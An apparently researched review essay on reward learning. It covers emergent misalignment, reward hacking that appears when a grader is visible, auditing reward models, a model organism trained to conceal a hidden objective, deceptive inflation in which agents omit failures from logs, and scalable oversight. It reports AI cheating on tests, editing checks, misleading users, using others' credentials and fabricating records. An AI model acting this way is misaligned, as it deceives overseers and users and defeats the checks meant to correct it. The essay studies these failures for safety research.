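In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved language model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. When training in a narrow fault leads to general bad behaviour like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

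The model could learn to write the same insecure code without becoming generally malicious when a user wanted it for a computer security class. One explanation is that a language model has learned from human text what kinds of people do what kinds of things. Training it on secret sabotage strengthens its tendency to act like a saboteur, who would probably do other harm too, while writing the code for a class fits a helpful character.

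Developers are unlikely to train a product on sabotage deliberately, but they do reward cheating by accident. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reported that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can lead to wider misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it has less reason to learn that it is a system that defies its instructions.

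*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether changing a model's general beliefs about cheating would also protect it from emergent misalignment. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Training on documents that present cheating as generally acceptable may protect a model less than telling it so when it cheats.

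Experiments like these also have to separate the effect of cheating from that of further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a way to do this. Some models practise in environments that reward cheating, including programming contests where they can see and sometimes edit the tests. Other models spend 50 training steps fixing bugs, with the original tests restored before grading so that editing them gains nothing. The researchers left one model out of their evaluations because reinforcement learning had damaged it so badly that only 11% of its answers on one test were usable.

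### Cheating that waits for a grader

After the Hugging Face incident, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied how faulty training tasks affect a model's behaviour. In work from August 2026, they deliberately trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It learned to cheat thoroughly, and it also hacked in a simulation of the conditions that had led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

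Hacker Opus did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to go rogue. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment. Its bad behaviour had spread from the graded tasks it trained on to very different graded tasks, but not to ordinary conversation.

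Cheating when a request looks like a test is less worrying than praising Hitler, since most users don't present their requests as tests. It is more of a concern for agents that work on their own, because a model could treat a software project's automated tests or a company's sales targets as a grader. The experiment does not establish how closely a situation has to resemble a test before the model cheats.

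Højmark and colleagues propose a more direct way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on reward. They use synthetic documents to give copies of a model contrasting beliefs about what graders reward. For example, one copy might believe that graders reward brief answers and another that they reward long ones. If the two copies behave differently, that is evidence that the model is following the reward, since a model with a settled habit should behave much the same under either belief.

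### Rewarding good character

Emergent misalignment, in which a little bad training can make a model broadly bad, gave Yudkowsky and others hope that a little good training might make one broadly good. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 fields to test them. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which in this case included withdrawing the claim and not inventing new citations. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

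The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The researchers then trained another model on beneficial behaviour in health conversations only. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of the improvements were significant. On impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is the best score. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance.

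Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the full set of conversations but replaced the reward for beneficial traits with one for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved results on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the reward favoured, not on the conversations alone.

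A model can still behave well in some ways and badly in others. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. The experiment by Qi and colleagues is also a reason for caution, because a model might learn to behave well whenever a conversation looks like an evaluation of its character, and most of the 53 measures are evaluations. The wide variety of formats and graders makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

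The good behaviour was fairly hard to undo. When the models were instructed to give poor medical guidance, the comparison model's average health score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on the traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. In another test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. Scores on three broader alignment evaluations then fell by an average of 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning, and by 0.10 for the model trained on the traits. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection, since this test compared the trait-trained model with one that had received none.

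### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the rewarded behaviour suggested about the model's character. Secretly inserting security flaws suggests malice, while gaming a faulty benchmark may suggest only that the model is good at passing tests. Hacker Opus could have learned to treat cheating as part of being graded, which would explain why it remained polite and law-abiding elsewhere. This is a guess, because nobody has shown that the model represents grading that way. The models also started with different amounts of training in good conduct, which may have affected how easily bad behaviour spread.

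The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggests that quick habits, such as an irritating writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to obtain a goal appear only where that goal is at stake. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the type of grader matters more. He suggests that a model can hack an automatic check but can only flatter or mislead a judge who applies looser criteria. If it recognises that people judge by looser criteria, it will behave worse around them in subtler ways. GPT-4o's flattery, which came partly from users' ratings, fits his suggestion.

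Byrnes's position fits Hacker Opus best. He expects an agent to learn whatever rule training consistently rewards, including exceptions, such as "behave well unless cheating will raise the grade". He would not have expected a language model to become a completely different agent, since he thinks it keeps many patterns from human text. Defenders of reward learning can point to the health experiment, where a small reward for honesty in medicine improved behaviour in programming, as one would expect if the model already had a general concept of good conduct. But Hacker Opus started with a similar understanding of human values and still learned to cheat.

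Turner's view is the best account of why the reason for an action matters. Training on insecure code can have different effects depending on whether the code is for a class or for sabotage, although the code may be the same. A theory based only on the behaviour a reward favours would not explain this difference. However, Turner's view is better at explaining such results than predicting them, because to predict what a reward will strengthen, a developer has to know what was going on inside the model when it earned the reward. Turner acknowledges in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that the central difficulty is controlling how an AI generalises from its training. The critics' worry about unpredictable generalisation therefore still applies, to the policy as well as the reward model.

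### How far developers can foresee the damage

These results show that one step in the doom argument fails. A developer who finds a flaw in a reward can't conclude that the trained model has bad values in general, since Hacker Opus learned from very bad rewards and still refused to help a terrorist. But a small flaw may do more than small damage, because learning one dishonest habit can affect a model's behaviour in conversations where the reward was never applied.

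Developers can predict the direction of a reward's effects on similar tasks, so if they reward cheating on programming tasks, they should expect more cheating on tasks like those. They are much worse at predicting how far the effects will spread to other behavior. Betley, Evans and colleagues were surprised that training a model on insecure code led it to praise Hitler, and Jagadeesh and colleagues were at first surprised that training for good conduct in health improved conduct elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' forecasts from a model's internal activations suggest that prediction can improve, but these forecasts are not yet reliable.

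Tests before release can miss the problem too. Hacker Opus would have passed many ordinary safety tests, and Qi and colleagues exposed its worst behaviour only by putting a grader in view. Developers can also overlook incidents that have already happened. When Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents, it at first missed one from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After finding it, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

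## Can a reward model be audited?

An audit could let developers find a reward model's errors before using it to train a policy, rather than after they appear in the policy. Critics doubt this is possible, because nobody can tell what a network rewards by inspecting it. To answer them, an audit would have to establish what the reward model rewards, where that differs from what its developers want, and whether it makes serious errors on answers nobody has examined.

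In some ways reward models are easy to examine, because auditors can run them on any text. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-word answer to a question, and Zang and colleagues altered questions and answers to see whether the reward model's confidence fell. In both cases the researchers decided beforehand what to test. Several newer methods are designed to find what a reward model rewards without researchers first choosing what to look for.

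### Turning scores into written criteria

One approach is to search for written instructions that make a language model judge answers as the reward model does. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method of this kind from OpenAI, called ARGO. It looks for the rubric that minimises the average, over many pairs of answers, of

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

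Here p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the probability a judge gives when it follows the rubric. The formula is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they match.

ARGO repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, which shows how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones. Finally, ARGO rewrites the language model's instructions to include what worked and what didn't.

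The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rubric put concrete results, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, calling them "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The second model's rubric favoured short, exact answers and penalised invented details. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first model's preferences could repeat GPT-4o's flattery. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the differences between the rubrics do not come only from the groups' tastes.

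ARGO exposed a different problem in a reward model for web pages. The model ranked one page above another because its layout looked better, even though its buttons were broken. A developer who knew this could add a separate check that the buttons work.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's judgements were about 76% accurate on new comparisons, while rubrics trained directly on the users' choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in people's choices, leaving a clearer pattern to describe.

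A rubric with 76% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing, leaves nearly a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained. Some of these are probably close calls. If the reward model gives the first answer a 55% chance of being better and the judge gives it 45%, they pick different winners, but the divergence is only 0.02. If those probabilities are 95% and 60%, they pick the same winner, yet the divergence is 0.33. An auditor should therefore check the reward model's probabilities in the cases where the judge disagreed, because a disagreement where the reward model strongly favored one answer may point to a preference that the rubric leaves out. The gap also arises because ARGO produces a single rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse when sales reports and legal documents need different standards.

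The 76% figure may also overstate how much the rubric explains, because some answers are plainly better than others and a capable judge would often agree with the reward model without any rubric. Even perfect agreement on the new comparisons would not rule out the rare, overrated answers in Fluri and colleagues' theorems, since those comparisons would contain almost none of them.

### Features that nobody intended

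Auditors can also take a list of features and measure how much each one adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. To these two intended features they added 17 that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. GPT-4 marked which texts had which features, and the researchers fitted the equation

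r = a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₉x₁₉

where each x is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and a depends on the prompt. Each β, which they call a feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

The researchers could see what training on Anthropic's comparisons changed because they had an earlier version of the reward model without that training. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, in a model whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Both changes were in the intended direction, though eloquent answers still had an advantage.

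Even so, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. The reward model may not be wrong in all of these. GPT-4 had no preference in 73% of all pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. When a reward model disagrees with its labels, auditors need another standard to decide which is wrong.

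Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the pairs to change their tone but not their meaning. Agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%, and mistakes became more likely when the preferred answer lost some of its positive tone or the rejected answer gained some. The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic way to decide which unintended features to test.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose the features. It read sampled answers with their scores and suggested features that might explain high scores. Other language models rewrote answers to add or remove a single feature. The search then kept features that raised the score but that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavored, and tried variations on them.

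The search covered the Skywork model with the best RewardBench 2 score and confirmed 10 of 17 candidate biases. In answers about politics, the model gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, it gave higher scores to answers that described the mistakes that get people caught. In answers about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points.

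The discovery about spacing depended on luck. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the search tried typing errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. When the researchers planted known biases to test their method, it often missed traits that were rare in the sampled answers. They found biases in only 7 of 20 topics and think they missed some others, though probably nothing obvious and widespread. The search also cannot find a flaw that the judge shares.

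A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface features that separate good answers from bad ones in RewardBench 2. For questions with precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features held up. Either these answers had no such features, or the method could not express them.

When a search finds a bias, developers can act on it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from only 50 pairs of answers, including a preference for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built around these biases made three reward models more resistant to answers that exploit them, with little loss of general accuracy.

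### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged the activations for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct ones. The difference, scaled to length one, gave them a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer:

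h′ = h − (p · h) p

If a reward model's activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction linked to a bias is p = (1, 0), removing the part of h that points along p leaves (0, 4). In an older reward model, this method cut the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced biases related to hedging and the order of answers. Removing all three biases together lowered the average accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

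The same method did not work for flattery. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. Auditors can measure this bias, but nobody has found a part of the network whose removal fixes it.

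A more ambitious tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that multiplies each feature's strength by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork model with 7.5 billion. An auditor can look up the weights and see, for example, that a feature for harmful advice has a negative weight.

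The feature descriptions are less reliable than the weights. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature, and some features activated too rarely to describe. One feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations also activated on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who saw that feature's positive weight might conclude that the model rewards ethics, when it may partly reward a polite ending.

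In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features matter by using them to edit training data. They identified 32 safety features among 16,384 in a small reward model, then used them to rank its training pairs. Dropping the 4% of pairs that did least for safety and retraining raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while dropping 4% at random raised it only to 93.0. Reversing the labels on the 5% of pairs that did most for safety cut the score to 71.8, but the score for ordinary conversation rose slightly. The features had therefore identified data that affected safety judgements. But a saboteur could use the same technique, and a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would not notice the damage.

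An explanation of a score can also be arithmetically exact and still misleading. The last step of an ordinary reward model multiplies its final activations by fixed weights and adds up the results, so anyone can calculate how much each component of the network contributed. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these contributions with how the score changed when a component's activations were replaced with those from the other answer in the pair. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if they put the components in the same order, was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf suggests that when one pathway through the network changes, others compensate.

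*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing features that earlier researchers had found in preference data. A feature that separates well-rewarded from badly rewarded text may also show only how long or complete the text is. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the 1,000 well-rewarded pieces of reasoning have a median length of 1,211 words, and the 1,000 badly rewarded ones have a median of 453. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the concepts a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data. One trained on ordinary text may have no feature for the unusual behaviour that an auditor most needs to find.

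### An audit with a known answer

An audit of a real reward model is hard to judge because nobody has a full list of the model's errors to compare it with. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) avoided this problem by using a model with a deliberately introduced flaw. The researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, and four teams of people then investigated it. The audited model was a policy, not a reward model, but its hidden goal was to get high scores from flawed reward models.

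Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model organism from Meta's Llama 3.3. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally to resist attempts to uncover its goal. The finished model also exploited biases it had only read about, because it had learned a general habit of doing whatever the documents had taught it that reward models rate highly.

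An automated interrogator almost never got the model to admit its biases, even when the interrogator had been told what they were. The researchers also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a text about an assistant that behaved strangely. These methods had exposed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from Anthropic's original model, but they essentially failed on the rebuilt one.

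Methods that looked inside the model did better. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that became active when the model added decimal places, recommended films or exploited other biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and to writing about machine learning, and the researchers, who already knew what they were looking for, aren't sure it would have led an auditor to the goal. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's next-word scores before and after training. In a model with these hidden biases, it found "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin", and "AI", which was the theme connecting all the biases.

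An outside auditor who could only chat with such a model would probably learn little. A developer has a better chance because it has the network's weights and earlier versions. Real reward models may be harder to audit than the planted case in one respect, because their errors don't necessarily share a theme.

### Testing the trained policy instead

Some developers might reasonably prefer to test only the policy, since that is what people will use. Turner pointed out that reward affects only what the policy tries, so many of a reward model's errors never matter. For example, chatbots rarely put three spaces between words, so a reward model that rewards such spacing may never train one to use it. Wang and colleagues accept that this applies to the biases they found, but think the biases are worth knowing because it is hard to predict which will appear during training. Tests of the policy can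 also reveal problems that the reward model does not contain, such as a habit of cheating that spreads to new tasks.

OpenAI acknowledges in an account of how it measures alignment that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. The company uses three approaches, each with gaps. One is fixed tests, which cover failures it already knows about and which models may recognise as tests. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested, but those that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

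Watching models at work covers a wider range of situations, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss them. When a safeguard blocks a bad action, it also prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The agents try to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user.

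A failed test of the policy shows that something went wrong in training, but not which reward caused it, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT's goblins. An audit of the reward model can find such a cause before training begins, and is less vulnerable to deception than a test of the policy. Developers therefore need audits to find faults in the reward, and tests to find which of those faults the policy learned, along with any others.

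### Readable criteria and unreadable judges

Only part of a rubric judge is easy to audit. Anyone can see whether the rubric omits accuracy, and can add it, but the network that applies the rubric is as opaque as a reward model.

Judges also favor traits that no rubric mentions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as evaluators. It reports an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for wordy ones. On vague or jargon-filled answers, the models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

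ARGO's rubrics became less explicit as they became more accurate. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model contained strict rules, such as a cap on the total score of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones gave percentage weights, including 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The last and most accurate rubric dropped most of the rules and weights and left the judge to balance the criteria. It shows that accuracy and natural language both count, but not which takes priority when they conflict.

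Sodhi and colleagues also don't know how reliably a developer could remove an unwanted preference by editing the rubric. A policy trained with the edited version might keep the unwanted behaviour or develop a new fault. Finding out would require comparing policies trained with the original and edited rubrics. Until then, a readable rubric is good evidence of what its writers intended but weaker evidence of what the judge will reward.

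### What an audit can certify

Audits can already establish specific claims about a reward model, for example that it overrates confident answers to a certain kind of question, that it penalizes inaccuracy less than another model does, or that a repair reduced a known bias without much loss of accuracy. They can also give a developer good reason to reject a reward model. A rubric like the one ARGO wrote for ordinary users might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery to OpenAI before any user saw it.

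Claims that a reward model has no serious errors are much harder to support. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about one in 1,000 answers of that kind. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million answers without a serious error, and someone would have to judge every one correctly.

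Even that limit holds only for the policy that wrote the answers. In the earlier example, the starting model wrote an overrated answer once in a million attempts, but after optimisation that answer made up 99.8% of the output. A certificate issued before training would have been accurate at the time but worthless by the end. Auditors therefore have to keep sampling the policy's new answers during training and deliberately search for bad answers with high scores.

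Auditors can increasingly find a reward model's common errors before training, so the critics' premise that reward models are opaque is too strong for those errors. The premise still holds for errors that appear only when a policy writes something unlike anything the auditors have sampled. An audit will also miss mistakes that the reward model shares with the people or models judging the answers, because those judges will record them as successes.

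## Can feedback keep up with models more capable than their judges?

When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp to the people comparing video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

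The reward model had correctly learned what people would approve of, but they were approving of the wrong thing. More comparisons filmed from the same angle would only have confirmed the mistake. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat this kind of error separately from poor generalisation. Critics of reward learning expect such errors to become more common as models become more capable than the people judging them, while defenders expect better tools and AI assistance to help the judges keep up.

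### Two behaviours that look alike

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when an evaluator sees only part of what happened. The evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about the events behind it, and scores what they believe. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns to reward

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

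Here s is what really happened, O(s) is what the evaluator saw, B is the probability they give to each possible explanation s′, and G is the true value of each course of events.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an assistant can install an optional program. A successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure reported in the log is worth −3, and a failure missing from the log is worth −4, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Not trying to install the program is worth 0. The log is empty after either an unreported failure or no attempt, so the evaluator can't tell them apart.

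Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure. They then score an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, compared with −3 for a reported failure. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that reports its failures earns 1.5 points on average, and the evaluator scores it correctly. An assistant that omits its failures from the log actually earns 1.0 but appears to earn 2.8, so training favours it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference between apparent and true value, here 1.8 points, the evaluation error.

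Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In this example, the assistant no longer benefits from it once the evaluator believes that more than 75% of empty logs conceal a failure. But if the evaluator doubts good work that they can't see, the assistant learns to waste effort proving that the work is good, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work instead of planning the next steps. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that when each course of events always produces the same observation, and the policies RLHF selects differ from the truly best ones, the RLHF policies must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

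### Learning from what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what behaviour an evaluator believed they were seeing, they could apply the feedback to that behaviour instead of to what actually happened. In the robot's case, developers would learn that people like the robot to grasp the ball, not just put its hand in front of it.

Even this correction may not recover the evaluator's values. In the installation example, suppose an unreported failure were worth 5 points and leaving the program alone were worth −1. An empty log would still score 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5, or −0.4. Even a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly could therefore conclude that unreported failures are good. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

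*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw, because people can't realistically be expected to assign probabilities to complete histories of events. Suppose a rater gives 3 points for working code and takes off 5 for a flaw. Two programs work but have a flaw each, and the rater notices only one of the flaws, so that program scores −2 and the other scores 3. A standard reward model may learn that flaws like the unnoticed one are fine. A learner that is given the rater's beliefs can infer from the two scores that a flaw takes off 5 points, then give both programs −2.

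This works only if the rater sometimes notices a flaw. If they never do, a reward function that gives extra points for flaws fits their feedback just as well. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model to represent what happened and an adapted version of that model to represent what a typical evaluator would believe happened. Developers would train a simple scorer on the second representation and apply it to the first. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it. Its most speculative step is getting a capable model to reproduce a person's blind spots.

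### Wrong assumptions about people

Skalse wanted to know how much damage small mistakes about people would do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had already studied this for rewards inferred from people's actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour leads to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But they had to construct that case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

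They also proved a more encouraging result:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward, θ̂ is the learner's estimate of it, and D is the average KL divergence between how the person behaves and how the learner assumes they behave. The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The proof assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it, which is usually but not always true. In simulations, and with real people's attempts at a lunar landing game, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

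The result gives developers a reason to improve their models of people, but little reassurance when the error is large. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is already full. The assistant replaces someone else's reservation with the user's, and the user, who sees only a successful booking, gives it a thumbs-up.

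Dragan adds that feedback can also mislead by being incomplete. People may reward a little persuasion during training because it helps, and the reward model may never learn that a lot of persuasion is bad. A system that remains uncertain about the reward would not assume that a lot of persuasion is also good, which supports Russell's case for uncertainty. But she warns that uncertainty does not help when feedback is systematically wrong, as in the restaurant example, where the user would give a thumbs-up every time.

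She worries that developers have no reliable way to turn an advanced model's knowledge of what people want into the training target. She no longer worries much that such models will lack this knowledge. She asked one model whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy, and it said no when she asked for an explanation and yes when she didn't.

### More convincing or more correct?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on approval made answers more convincing but hardly more correct. In three set-ups, the researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the set-ups. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that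 people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code. The reward model never saw the passage the questions were about, and the policy saw only a short extract, from which about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. Training could therefore reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer base model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

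They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that models in real products have done so. Even so, the original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The corrected version suggests that when a policy can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, becoming more accurate is a good way to earn reward.

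*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that had information their customers lacked. Customers could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. The assistants were trained to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction. When the product data did not say whether a feature was present, one model claimed that the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the data showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it.

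These models were small, and the researchers chose immediate satisfaction as the goal in order to test its effects, so current chatbots might mislead people less often. The result still fits Lang and colleagues' theory, because customers rewarded what they believed they were buying. A reward based on satisfaction after the product arrived might have had a very different effect.

Developers may not notice errors like these in their data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in standard test results. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers do not report how often raters agreed. Even high agreement would not rule out a shared mistake, since everyone who watched the robot through the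 same camera could have been fooled in the same way.

### AI assistance for human judges

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling as their main answer to this problem. Developers would train assistants on tasks that people can judge, use those assistants to help people judge harder tasks, and train the next assistants on the resulting judgements. For example, developers might train one assistant to explain the design of smaller programs and another to look for security flaws in them. A person could then use both assistants to help assess a large program.

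*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested the judging part of this idea on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. A small language model answered 46.1% of them correctly, and people answering unaided did worse. People who critiqued the model's answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The gains are modest, and some may come from having other attempts to read. The results also don't show whether errors would build up if developers trained each generation of assistants on judgements made with help from the previous one.

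Assistants can also help by pointing out mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to critique. Better assistance may therefore only offset the growing difficulty of judging.

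Elasky and colleagues' own experiment used weaker AI models as judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by between 7 and 16 points compared with using the proposer alone. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which would reward mistakes if accepted during training.

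In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A judge who could not find a flaw alone might recognise it once one of the systems points it out.

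*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

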